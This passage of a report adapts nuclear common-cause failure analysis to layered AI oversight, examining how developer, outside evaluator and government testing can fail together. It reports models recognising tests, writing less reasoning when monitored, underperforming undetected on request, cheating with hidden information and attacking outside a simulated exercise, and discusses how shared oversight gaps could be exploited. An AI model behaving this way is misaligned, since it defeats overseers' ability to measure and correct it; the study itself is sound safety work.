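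| Operating staff (OF) | Do the same few people decide what follows from both layers' findings? | The names and roles of the people who approve a release |
| Internal environment (EI) | Could something about the model itself distort both layers' results? | The model's written reasoning in each layer's tests, and its behaviour in real use |
| External environment (EE) | Do both layers depend on the same funder, government or market? | Accounts, grant records, official acts |

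The comparison with a power plant is less exact here than for hardware, because a plant's crew tests its own pumps while an overseer tests somebody else's model. Strictly, pump maintenance corresponds to the upkeep of the overseer's own tests, including how often it renews its biology questions. The table also applies the maintenance codes to testing models, because deadlines and staff shortages affect that work too. The operating codes cover what people do with the test results.

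### One release date

Until recently, external evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators who test the same model this way share a deadline set by the developer.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 is a clear example of shared timing. UK AISI had three working days with the model, and the US institute, then called CAISI, had a week. Apollo Research received one version on 24 January and a second on 26 January, but gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing suitable experiments would take a long time. Under step one's definitions, this counts as a failure to test. These details come from a blog post by miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger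 compiled them with an AI model's help, checked some of them and advises readers to consult the original sources.

The table adds two later models. The Astra entry comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
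| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. UK AISI had three business days with Opus 4.6.

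Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The longest any outside tester had with GPT-5 in 2025 was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But METR had only seven days with GPT-4.5 earlier that year, so short testing periods aren't new. The published figures cover different testers and leave out many models, so they can't show a trend.

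A short testing period limits how many times an evaluator can run a test. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, an evaluator with time for only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels, and two such evaluators would have a 71% chance of both seeing none. Their samples would be independent, but the shared deadline would have made both too small.

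Apollo could presumably do so many runs in three days because OpenAI gave it high-throughput access for two of them. Other testers often share one access point with a usage cap, according to Axios, so one evaluator's large test may leave less capacity for another's. With Opus 4.6, Apollo's problem was the time it takes to design new experiments, which even unlimited runs wouldn't have solved.

Nuclear plants defend against this by staggering their tests. Suppose crews test each of two pumps once a year, and a bad repair instruction causes the same hidden fault in both at a random time. If crews test both pumps every January, the fault stays hidden for six months on average. If they test one in January and the other in July, and check the other pump as soon as they find a fault in one, the average falls to three months. Overseers could stagger the reviews of their test questions in the same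 way.

Staggering could also help before a release. If the government institute starts a month before the outside evaluator, anything odd it finds can guide the evaluator's tests. But the institute then tests an earlier version of the model, so somebody has to repeat a sample of its tests on the final one.

A minimum test period, such as 20 business days, helps each layer catch more, but all the layers still have the same deadline. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators, who would see a model throughout its development. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing applies to any evaluator.

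### Shared written methods

A shared test method can mislead overseers in the same way that a wrong calibration procedure misleads the crews who follow it. If the method leaves out a danger, none of the overseers will look for it.

So far, overseers seem to share few detailed methods. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing in September that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. The lack of standards probably makes individual evaluations worse, but it also stops one method's mistakes from spreading to every layer of oversight.

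The tests of Astra's cyber abilities show the value of using different methods. The security company Irregular ran its own three sets of tests and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its defences switched on. OpenAI's experts instead asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra succeeded on both, taking 41 hours in total for the browser and less than 12 for the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which the company's rules require the strictest cyber safeguards.

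If OpenAI had only repeated Irregular's tests, it might have put Astra at a lower level. The targets differed, and OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But they show that a competent evaluator can miss an ability that another finds with a different method.

The clearest risk of a shared method is that a developer follows the EU Code, its regulator, the AI Office, judges it by the same Code, and both could miss a danger that the Code doesn't cover. The Code's wording may reduce the risk a little, because it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice, so evaluators have to work out their own methods.

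A sensible compromise is to standardise testing conditions, such as time, access and reporting, but let the people running each layer design their own tests. Where a common test protocol is unavoidable, they can set aside part of their time for tests outside it.

### People who move between overseers

The closest equivalent of a shared maintenance crew would be one contractor running tests for both the developer and the outside evaluator. More often, people move between organisations and bring their ideas about what is dangerous and how to test for it.

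METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. It also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

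A developer's former employee may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues, or may share their blind spots. Conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with the reluctance. For example, the Illinois rule against auditors having a financial interest in the developer would presumably exclude someone who had kept shares in the company, but not someone who had only learned to test models there.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. That seems right. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and METR says it has struggled to hire enough researchers. Banning former employees would leave evaluators with fewer people and less knowledge, which could raise their miss rates by more than it reduced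 the coupling.

A better defence is to mix backgrounds. An evaluator could include at least one person who has never worked for a frontier developer when choosing what to test for. It could also keep former employees of a developer off assessments of that company for a fixed period after they leave it. If the evaluator published its staff's previous employers, outsiders could answer the checklist question.

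Oversight of different developers can also depend on the same people. METR has placed six researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic, according to the industry comments in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A blind spot at METR could therefore affect the checks on both companies. A checklist for a single release wouldn't show this, so the analyst should note which other developers each evaluator works for.

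### Who sets the threshold, and who decides

Two layers can run different tests with different staff and still apply the same rule to the results. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three tests of advanced biology and set a provisional danger threshold for each. It based all three thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not cross any of them.

OpenAI writes that these thresholds are hard to set and that it expects to change them. If the experts were too relaxed about one test, they may have been too relaxed about the others, so the three reassuring results are not fully independent. The same error would affect other layers if an outside evaluator used OpenAI's thresholds to interpret its own scores. The defence is to have different experts set the thresholds for each layer before they see any results.

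Contracts can also limit what several evaluators report. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as thezvi describes it, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

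These terms seem fairly reasonable for one evaluator, but if the other three assessors also accepted them, the same kind of finding could be missing from all four reports.

The evaluators' access to employees is another shared weakness. In early October, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees afraid to talk will probably say less to every evaluator, so all the outside layers would lose a source of information at once.

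Evaluators may also hold back by choice. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but when a company can withdraw from testing, evaluators have a reason to be more careful about criticism than about praise.

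A few people at the developer usually decide how to act on safety findings. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards, and the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Apollo, UK AISI and OpenAI's own testers all produced findings about the model, but none could stop the release without OpenAI's leadership.

Under step one's rules, an overseer hasn't failed if it gave a clear warning that the developer ignored. Astra is a harder case. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence about its alignment either way, because Apollo had little time and the model often recognised the tests. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, which is somewhat broader than Apollo's conclusion. The analyst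 should record such a result as a degraded test, because recording it as clean would treat an inconclusive test as one that found no problem.

A second group of decision-makers would break this coupling. For example, an evaluator could send serious findings to a regulator as well as to the developer.

### The model under test

Hot fluid can damage every valve it flows through, even if the valves have different makers and maintenance crews. In AI oversight, the model under test is like the fluid because it passes through every layer. A property of the model can distort every layer's results, even if the layers use different tests, staff and schedules.

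The most important such property now is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by looking for signs in the model's written reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that in tests of behaviour, a model may appear more honest or cooperative than it would in real use, particularly if it infers that it will be released only if it appears safe. In tests of ability, it could perform below its real level.

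Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. OpenAI also measured a broader behavior, reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. This became slightly more common during the training of both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the size of the increase depended on the training data.

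UK AISI had a similar problem with different tests, simulated cybersecurity exercises in which Astra had internet access that seemed accidental. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, but its reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated, and UK AISI couldn't tell how much this affected the model's actions.

Apollo worries that awareness of being tested may have made Astra look safer than it is. UK AISI worries that Astra may have attacked because it recognised a simulation, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that this coupling always hides problems, because it can also cause false alarms.

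*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experimental evidence that awareness of being tested changes results. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's covert behaviour increased when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

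The findings in other settings are mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found signs that models suspected they were being tested in 19% of dangerous single-exchange tasks and in 6% of dangerous tasks where the model controlled the robot step by step. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes with such signs and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. But *SayDo* concludes that awareness of being tested doesn't systematically influence outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but carried out the instruction anyway.

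A single awareness rate is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a result is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds of awareness affect behaviour differently. For example, a model that thinks an exercise is testing its abilities is more likely to do what the user asks. The paper recommends reporting how often each kind occurs.

Adding more oversight layers does little against this problem. Suppose a tenth of dangerous models recognise every test and behave well during it, and each layer independently misses 5% of the rest. Two layers together would miss 10.2% of dangerous models. A third would reduce that only to 10.0%, because the models that recognise every test would pass its tests too.

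These figures are invented. The running example is about dangerous abilities, but most of the evidence above comes from tests of behaviour. There is less evidence that models hide abilities without being told to. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to by researchers, could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. An analyst should mark the internal environment as a coupling for every pair and treat the coupling's size as unknown.

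Cheating by the model can also distort measurements. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly used hidden information to complete difficult tests, according to Business Standard. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if the cheated tasks count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. Two layers that count cheating differently could seem to disagree about a model even if they saw the same behaviour, so each layer should publish how it counts cheating.

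The overseers' main way of detecting awareness is a shared weakness. OpenAI and Apollo both look for it in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that this reasoning is less informative in Astra than in earlier models. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write much less. If this trend continues, measured awareness could fall at every layer while actual awareness stays the same or rises.

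One defence is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra writing the final turn of each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, far less than in Apollo's tests, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. In the original work, which several models had done, the rate was 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, it also found about 57% fewer serious problems for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. This filter would miss any awareness that the models didn't write down.

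The overseers could also measure how recognisable their tests are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for this that works with any test compatible with Inspect, the UK institute's toolkit. If models recognise the developer's tests easily but the institute's rarely, the institute's results deserve more weight.

The strongest defence is probably evidence that doesn't come from tests. Apollo's team at OpenAI will examine how models behave in tests, whether training gave them a reason to work against their developers, and whether they have tried to do so in internal use. Training records and logs of real work have their own faults, but a model's ability to recognise a test has little effect on them.

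### Funders, politics and competition

Overseers share an external environment of funders, governments and a market, and a change in any of these can weaken several overseers at once.

Curi reports that METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and CNBC reports that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for its Hugging Face investigation. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Evaluators that refuse developers' money could still share a donor. If two evaluators depend on the same foundation, both could lose staff when the foundation changes its priorities, and both might neglect a risk that doesn't interest it. Checking for this requires a list of each evaluator's donors.

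Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a closer financial tie to the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic itself thinks that in the long term, funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

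Pooled funding would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding payment. But a single pool that paid every evaluator would also be a coupling factor, because a cut would affect all of them. Two or three separate pools would be safer, though harder to organise.

Overseers that rely on government money are exposed to political pressure. Hatheway notes that the Trump administration reorganised the US institute, which industry sources described as sidelined, and that in December 2025 the White House issued an executive order to counter state AI regulation. The same administration thus put pressure on both a national overseer and state regulators. Private evaluators face some of the same pressure. Curi reports that some White House officials see existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies, and that people at METR have been criticised for ties to effective altruism,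 a movement long concerned with AI risk.

This makes the UK institute a valuable partner for US evaluators, since a decision in Washington can't change its budget or mandate. But none of it shows that an overseer missed a danger because of politics.

Competition affects every layer through the developer. Rodriguez points out that delaying a release gives a company's rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. She also describes a clause OpenAI added to its safety rules in 2025, under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a release could change how OpenAI responds to every overseer's findings at once.

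Competition is also a likely reason for the short test periods. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers grant access voluntarily, evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He sees short test periods and limited access as consequences. A legal minimum test period for all developers would help with both problems, because companies could comply without losing ground to rivals and evaluators would not have to ask for the time as a favour.

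### The remaining rows for the running example

The table gives the public evidence for the three pairs up to December 2026. An entry for one company or evaluator doesn't show that the same tie exists for others.

| Category | Developer and outside evaluator | Developer and government institute | Outside evaluator and government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test schedule | The release date limits the evaluator; the developer can start earlier | The release date limits the institute; the developer can start earlier | One release date for both, as with Claude Opus 4.6 |
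| Test procedure | Different methods for Astra's cyber abilities | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| Test staff | METR employs former staff of frontier developers | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| Operating procedure | OpenAI may ask Apollo for redactions | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| Operating staff | The developer's leadership decides on release | The developer's leadership decides on release | Both depend on the developer's leadership to act |
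| Internal environment | OpenAI and Apollo both found awareness of tests in Astra | OpenAI and UK AISI both report that it may affect their results | Apollo and UK AISI both report that it may affect their results |
| External environment | Competition; payment, if the developer pays the evaluator | Competition | Competition; US politics, if both are American; no information on common donors |

Six of the 21 cells have no public evidence, and all six involve the government institute. An institute could fill most of them by publishing its rules on staff who move to or from developers, the terms on which developers may ask it to withhold findings, and the written standards it follows. None of this would reveal its test questions.

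## Ties the nuclear categories leave out

If a regulator had its own tests, staff, methods and budget, a reviewer using the ICDE coupling codes would find nothing tying it to the government institute. But if the law lets the regulator examine a model only after the institute refers it, the regulator will never see a model that the institute wrongly cleared. Nuclear analysts know this kind of tie well and deliberately exclude it from their common-cause data.

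### Why the nuclear codes exclude them

A plant's risk model usually contains fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to the component failures that could cause it. If two pumps share a power supply, that supply appears separately in the tree, so also counting power cuts as common-cause failures of the pumps would count the same danger twice. Common-cause statistics therefore cover the failures that remain after analysts have modelled the known links. The Nuclear Energy Agency calls these remaining events "residual" and writes that no rigid border separates them from the modelled ones.

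A link can also be missing from both places. *Expending the Scope of ICDE* (Brück, Kreuser et al., 2016) describes two events in the emergency cooling systems of German reactors. Each system has four parallel trains, and in each train a high-pressure pump and a low-pressure pump draw water from the same tank. In one event, wrongly set valves left three of the four tanks with too little boron, which the water needs to slow the nuclear reaction. In the other, staff misinterpreted a signal, and all four tanks held too little water. No pump had failed, so the events lay outside the pumps' boundaries, and recent German risk models didn't include the state of the tanks either.

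AI oversight usually has no fault tree, so a checklist built from the coupling codes misses all its links of this kind. ICDE's cause code C covers the state of another component, but the checklist leaves out cause codes. Analysts also seem to use code C little for links between systems. NEA coded none of its 25 cross-system events as C, although in one of them a faulty change to one water system stopped another system's pumps.

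An older nuclear scheme, EPRI's classification from the 1980s, did have separate classes for these links. It sorted unavailable components into six classes, four of which covered cascades and functional unavailability.

### A layer that waits for another

A functional input dependency exists when one component can't work until another supplies something, such as power or a start signal. The dependent component is sound and works again once the input returns.

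Brück and colleagues describe a German plant where staff disabled the automatic start of all eight emergency diesel generators for a test. Because the test instructions were misleading, staff didn't restore it afterwards. For about 15 hours, operators would have had to start the generators by hand in a power cut.

The regulator that needs a referral is in a similar position. Suppose the institute misses 10% of dangerous models, and the regulator misses 10% of those it examines. If both examined every model independently and either could stop a release, 10 of every 1,000 dangerous models would get past them. If the regulator sees only the 900 models that the institute refers, and only the regulator can stop a release, the institute's 100 misses and the regulator's 90 all get through. That total of 190 compares with 100 if the institute worked alone and could stop releases itself.

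Referral still saves the regulator's time, and a second look can clear safe models that the institute flagged by mistake. But the second look can't catch unsafe models that the institute failed to flag.

Incident reporting can create the same tie. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but an agency with no other source of information can't respond to an incident the developer failed to recognise. Access to unreleased models, which step one recorded as a functional dependency on the developer, is another example of this tie.

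A power to examine models without a referral is the equivalent of starting a diesel by hand. The European Commission has a similar power under the AI Act. A regulator with few staff could examine a random tenth of the models that the institute cleared. In the example, it would examine 10 of the 100 missed models and catch nine. Those catches would barely change the total, but they would reveal that the institute had a problem.

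### One examination counted twice

In a shared equipment dependency, two systems use the same piece of equipment, so one fault can disable both. The German tanks are an example, because the high-pressure and low-pressure pumps look like two separate ways of cooling the reactor, but both draw on the same tank and can fail if it runs low.

Oversight has the same weakness when one body adopts another's verdict. SB 813 directs California officials to accept, where practicable, an audit report written for a similar requirement elsewhere. If they check none of it, both legal requirements depend on a single examination.

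Reliance is often partial. Suppose each layer misses a share p of dangerous models when it examines them itself, and the second layer copies the first one's verdict in a share r of cases. Then:

share both miss = p × (r + (1 − r)p)

With p = 10%, the two layers' joint miss rate is 1% if the second never copies the first, 5.5% if it copies half the time, and 10% if it always copies. An average can hide differences between tasks, so the analyst has to ask about each task separately. For example, a regulator with good programmers and no biologists might check every cyber verdict and copy every biology verdict, which would make its joint miss rate 1% for cyber and 10% for biology.

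A verdict can also be secondhand. An auditor might cite an evaluator's report that in turn repeats the developer's scores. Tracing each verdict back to the people who examined the model reveals this.

### A mistake that cancels later checks

In a cascade failure, one component's failure makes another fail, and repairing the first alone doesn't restore the second. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives the example of auxiliary feedwater pumps that can't pump because leaking check valves have let them fill with steam. Fixing the valves doesn't clear the steam from the pumps. Some risk models include this link explicitly, while others rely on the common-cause statistics to cover it.

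The closest case in AI oversight is a duty that applies only once the developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, which triggers its strictest cyber safeguards. If a developer with similar rules wrongly placed a dangerous model below its threshold, the strict safeguards, an extra outside test and a board review would never start, since all three depend on that classification. An auditor who checked only compliance wouldn't object, because the rules required nothing more.

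If the developer discovers the mistake a month after release, it can add safeguards, but it can't go back and run the checks before release. If it published the model's weights, it can't recall them either.

On paper, this developer has four protections: the decision about the threshold and the three measures tied to it. If each failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together once in 10,000 cases. But the three measures depend on the decision, so all four would fail together at least once in ten cases.

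One defence is to trigger some duties with a fact that outsiders can check more easily, such as the amount of computing used in training, though this is a crude measure of danger and would cover some harmless models. Another is to treat every new frontier model as above the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise. A missing test would then delay a release instead of cancelling the checks. This is safer, but it also delays safe models.

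### When the cause can adapt

Unlike a flood in a nuclear plant, a developer or a capable model may adapt to whatever its overseers have in common, so a gap that accidents would rarely expose could become the usual way past those overseers.

Adaptation doesn't require bad intent. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model answers a dangerous biology question, and the developer tries to fix the problem by training the model to refuse that question and others like it. A second evaluator who asks similar questions now sees a safe model, but differently worded requests may still get dangerous answers.

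Suppose two layers would both miss the same 1.8% of dangerous models by accident, and in a share *a* of cases somebody or something adapts by finding a gap they share and getting through it. The joint miss rate is then a + (1 − a) × 1.8%. If a is 5%, the joint miss rate is 6.7%. Halving the accidental rate would reduce it only to 5.9%, because most of the misses come from adaptation.

Nobody knows the value of a, and it may be close to zero. OpenAI's tests of Astra show that a model can adapt to monitoring and can fail tests on request, but not that it would do so on its own initiative against several overseers. None of the cases in the earlier steps shows a developer steering a dangerous model through a gap that it knew its overseers shared.

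Nuclear records can't supply *a* either, because corrosion and misread procedures don't respond to a plant's defences. O'Connor and Mosleh point out in *A General Cause Based Methodology* that the popular common-cause models ignore the defences of the particular system and cover only identical backup components. Overseers are far from identical. Frequencies don't even transfer cleanly between power plants. Chatri and colleagues report that two trial calculations for diesel generators and centrifugal pumps confirmed that analysts must first discard the groups and events that don't apply to their plant.

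Because adaptation is possible, it also matters who else knows about a shared item and whether they could use it, wherever the checklist finds a tie. Suppose two evaluators share 50 biology questions. If only their own staff have seen the questions, the main worry is that one is faulty, but a developer that had also seen them could train on them.

Staggered reviews on fixed dates protect against accidental faults, but a developer that knows the dates could release a model just before a review, so some reviews should happen at unpredictable times. A clean record is weaker evidence than it would be for pumps, because it may only mean that nobody has tried to exploit the gap yet.

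A completed checklist would help anyone looking for a gap in oversight. ICDE's way of protecting confidential plant data is a workable model for limiting access. Only members who have contributed data can see the event records, but the lessons appear in public reports. Overseers could likewise publish the kinds of ties they found and the defences they chose, and keep the details of unrepaired weaknesses among themselves.

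### The added rows

The table adds four rows to the checklist.

| Row | Definition | Test for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | One layer can't act until another does | If the other layer did nothing, could this one still examine the model? Use the row if it couldn't |
| Borrowed verdict | One examination counts for both layers | Trace both verdicts back to the people who examined the model. Use the row if both lead to the same examination |
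| Cancelled check | One layer's mistake removes another layer's check, and correcting the mistake doesn't restore it | If the first layer wrongly reports no danger, does the other's duty to check disappear? Use the row if a later correction would come too late |
| Foreknowledge | The developer knows both layers' methods well enough to prepare for them | Before testing starts, could the developer list most of what each layer will test? Use the row if it could do so for both |

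Every row except the last describes a tie that runs in one direction, so the analyst has to check each pair in both directions. For example, the institute may depend on the developer for access, while the developer can test without the institute.

A referral that arrives too late has the same effect as a cancelled check. The analyst should label the tie a "referral" if the waiting layer could still do its job after the other layer acted, and a "cancelled check" if it couldn't.

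In the running example, public evidence supports a "referral" entry for two of the three pairs, since the outside evaluator and the institute both need the developer to supply an unreleased model. There is no sign of a referral tie between the evaluator and the institute. The entries in the other three rows are mostly "not enough information". An evaluator could settle the "foreknowledge" row by stating which of its tests the developer saw beforehand.

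### Does a longer list prove anything?

Anyone can find more with a checklist by adding rows. If the list grows whenever it misses something, no result could count against it. So a new row should stay only if it records a tie that can't be coded under any existing row.

That rule excludes several plausible additions. Common funders don't need a row, because the external environment row already covers them. A common employer can go there too, because it funds both teams. A model that recognises every test belongs in the internal environment row, so "foreknowledge" covers only what the developer knows.

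The nuclear categories clearly leave out "referral", as the regulator at the start of this section shows. "Cancelled check" is closer to the operating procedure row, which covers whether one rule decides what both layers count as dangerous. But two layers can set different thresholds and still be tied if one has to act only when the developer reports crossing the developer's own threshold. The categories also leave out "foreknowledge", because two evaluators with nothing else in common may each have sent their test plans to the same developer.

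"Borrowed verdict" has the weakest case for a separate row. An analyst could use the test staff category for an audit that serves two states, because the same people tested for both. The argument for a separate row is that the remedies differ. A different crew helps when there are two examinations, but a borrowed verdict comes from only one, so somebody first has to carry out a second. If analysts in a trial keep coding such cases under test staff without losing anything, the row should be removed.

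The nuclear project has extended its own scheme similarly. Under the 2011 guidelines, an analyst who finds no suitable code for the way a component failed must define a new one and also count the independent failures of that kind. Likewise, anyone who adds a row to the AI checklist should apply it to every pair already examined. NEA's study of cross-system failures first defined three levels of dependency, then added a fourth for events that affected several groups of components within one system. ICDE has since expanded to include safety-culture markings and cross-component events.

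After events at the Byron plant in 2012 and Forsmark in 2013, Brück and colleagues argued for collecting data on failures that cross component groups. At each plant, a fault in the grid connection unbalanced the electricity supply and disabled motors in several groups at once. Engineers knew of this type of failure in theory, but no risk model included it. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Phase VIII of the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project* later defined such events as a single failure mechanism affecting several groups at the same time.

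ICDE's additions had a firmer basis than the four AI rows proposed here, which come from reasoning about how oversight is organised. Actual failures prompted ICDE's cross-component category. ICDE also tests its guidelines for a new component type on real data before approving them, and Chatri and colleagues put the time from first draft to data exchange at one and a half to two years.

Some of these ties arguably don't belong in a coupling checklist at all. Brück and colleagues think that better risk models would suit the German tanks better than new coupling factors would. The equivalent for AI would be a diagram of which layers wait for, copy or trigger which others. The three one-way rows could move to that diagram once someone draws it. Until then, the checklist is an easy way to collect the information the diagram needs.

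The four added rows don't come from the ICDE coupling codes, so a tie found only through them is not evidence in favour of those codes. Analysts should therefore report results for the original and added rows separately.

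## Coding real events, and checking that analysts agree

Analysts use the checklist to look for ties between overseers before anything has gone wrong. To find out whether those ties lead to joint failures, they need records of real events. These records are of little use if two analysts code the same documents differently.

### What goes into a record

An ICDE event record has a factual part and an interpretive part. The factual part gives the dates, how the components failed, the number of exposed components, how the problem was found and a description of what happened. In the interpretive part, the analyst scores the impairments and chooses codes for the event cause, coupling factor and corrective action. The Nuclear Energy Agency calls the analyst's reasons for classifying an event as common-cause "subjective" and requires a written explanation. Separating the parts also helps with AI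 oversight, because two coders can then see whether they disagree about the facts or the interpretation.

Analysts give each exposed component a letter for how impaired it is, and each letter corresponds to a number in the NRC's scheme. The last column of the table is a new translation for AI overseers, based on the definition of failure in step one.

| Code | Number | Nuclear example | AI oversight equivalent |
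|---|---|---|---|
| C (complete failure) | 1 | A pump won't start | A layer finds nothing, or never tests |
| D (degraded) | 0.5 | A pump runs with hot bearings | A layer gives only a vague warning |
| I (incipient) | 0.1 | A pump has a small leak that could grow | A layer gives a clear warning, but some of its test questions are going out of date |
| W (working) | 0 | A pump meets its specifications | A layer gives a clear warning in time |

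A pump with faulty wiring gets a C if it certainly wouldn't have started, even if nobody needed it to. If one pump fails and the plant replaces the same part in the others as a precaution, the others each get an I. Similarly, if one evaluator missed a capability because of a wrong answer key, and a second evaluator corrected its own copy of the key before using it, the first would get a C and the second an I.

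The shared-cause factor is the analyst's confidence that the impairments had the same cause. The guidelines illustrate the levels with examples:

- **High (1):** Three valves have the same internal damage from the same flaw in the steam system.
- **Medium (0.5):** One valve has a worn hinge pin and another a misaligned one, but poor repair instructions could explain both.
- **Low (0.1):** One pump has a loose fitting and another lacks a small part. Bad training might explain both, but that is a guess.

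Events with clearly different causes score 0 and rarely enter the database.

The time factor, explained in step one for standby equipment, works differently for equipment in constant use. Two failures get full weight if they happen within the time the equipment must run in an emergency, and half weight if they are further apart but within a month. Continuous monitoring of AI agents is more like this kind of equipment than like a test before release.

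Two of ICDE's default rules would work badly for AI oversight. If a description is vague, the analyst scores the component as a complete failure, and if the report doesn't mention causes, the analyst scores the shared-cause factor as High. These rules may be reasonably cautious for similar pumps in one plant, but public information about AI overseers is so thin that they would turn missing information into evidence of common-cause failure. Analysts coding AI events should instead enter "not enough information" and calculate the result with both the lowest and highest plausible scores.

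### Combining the scores

The NRC combines the scores into an impact vector, a list of the probabilities that no components, one component, two components and so on would fail in such an event.

Suppose three layers examine a dangerous model. The developer's testers find nothing (1), the outside evaluator gives a vague warning (0.5), and the government institute gives a clear warning but uses partly outdated questions (0.1). The analyst treats each score as that layer's probability of failure. If the shared-cause factor is 0.5 and the time factor is 1, half of each result counts as common-cause.

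| Layers that fail | Calculation | Probability | Part counted as common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Two | (1 × 0.5 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.5 × 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three | 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The method counts the other half as separate failures, which total 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.8 of a single failure. In the common-cause part, outcomes with at least two failures total 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275.

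That number helps rank events. For example, if two layers find nothing and the analyst's confidence in a shared cause is Low, the common-cause part is only 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. An investigator with time for one case should probably start with the first event, even though only one of its layers failed completely.

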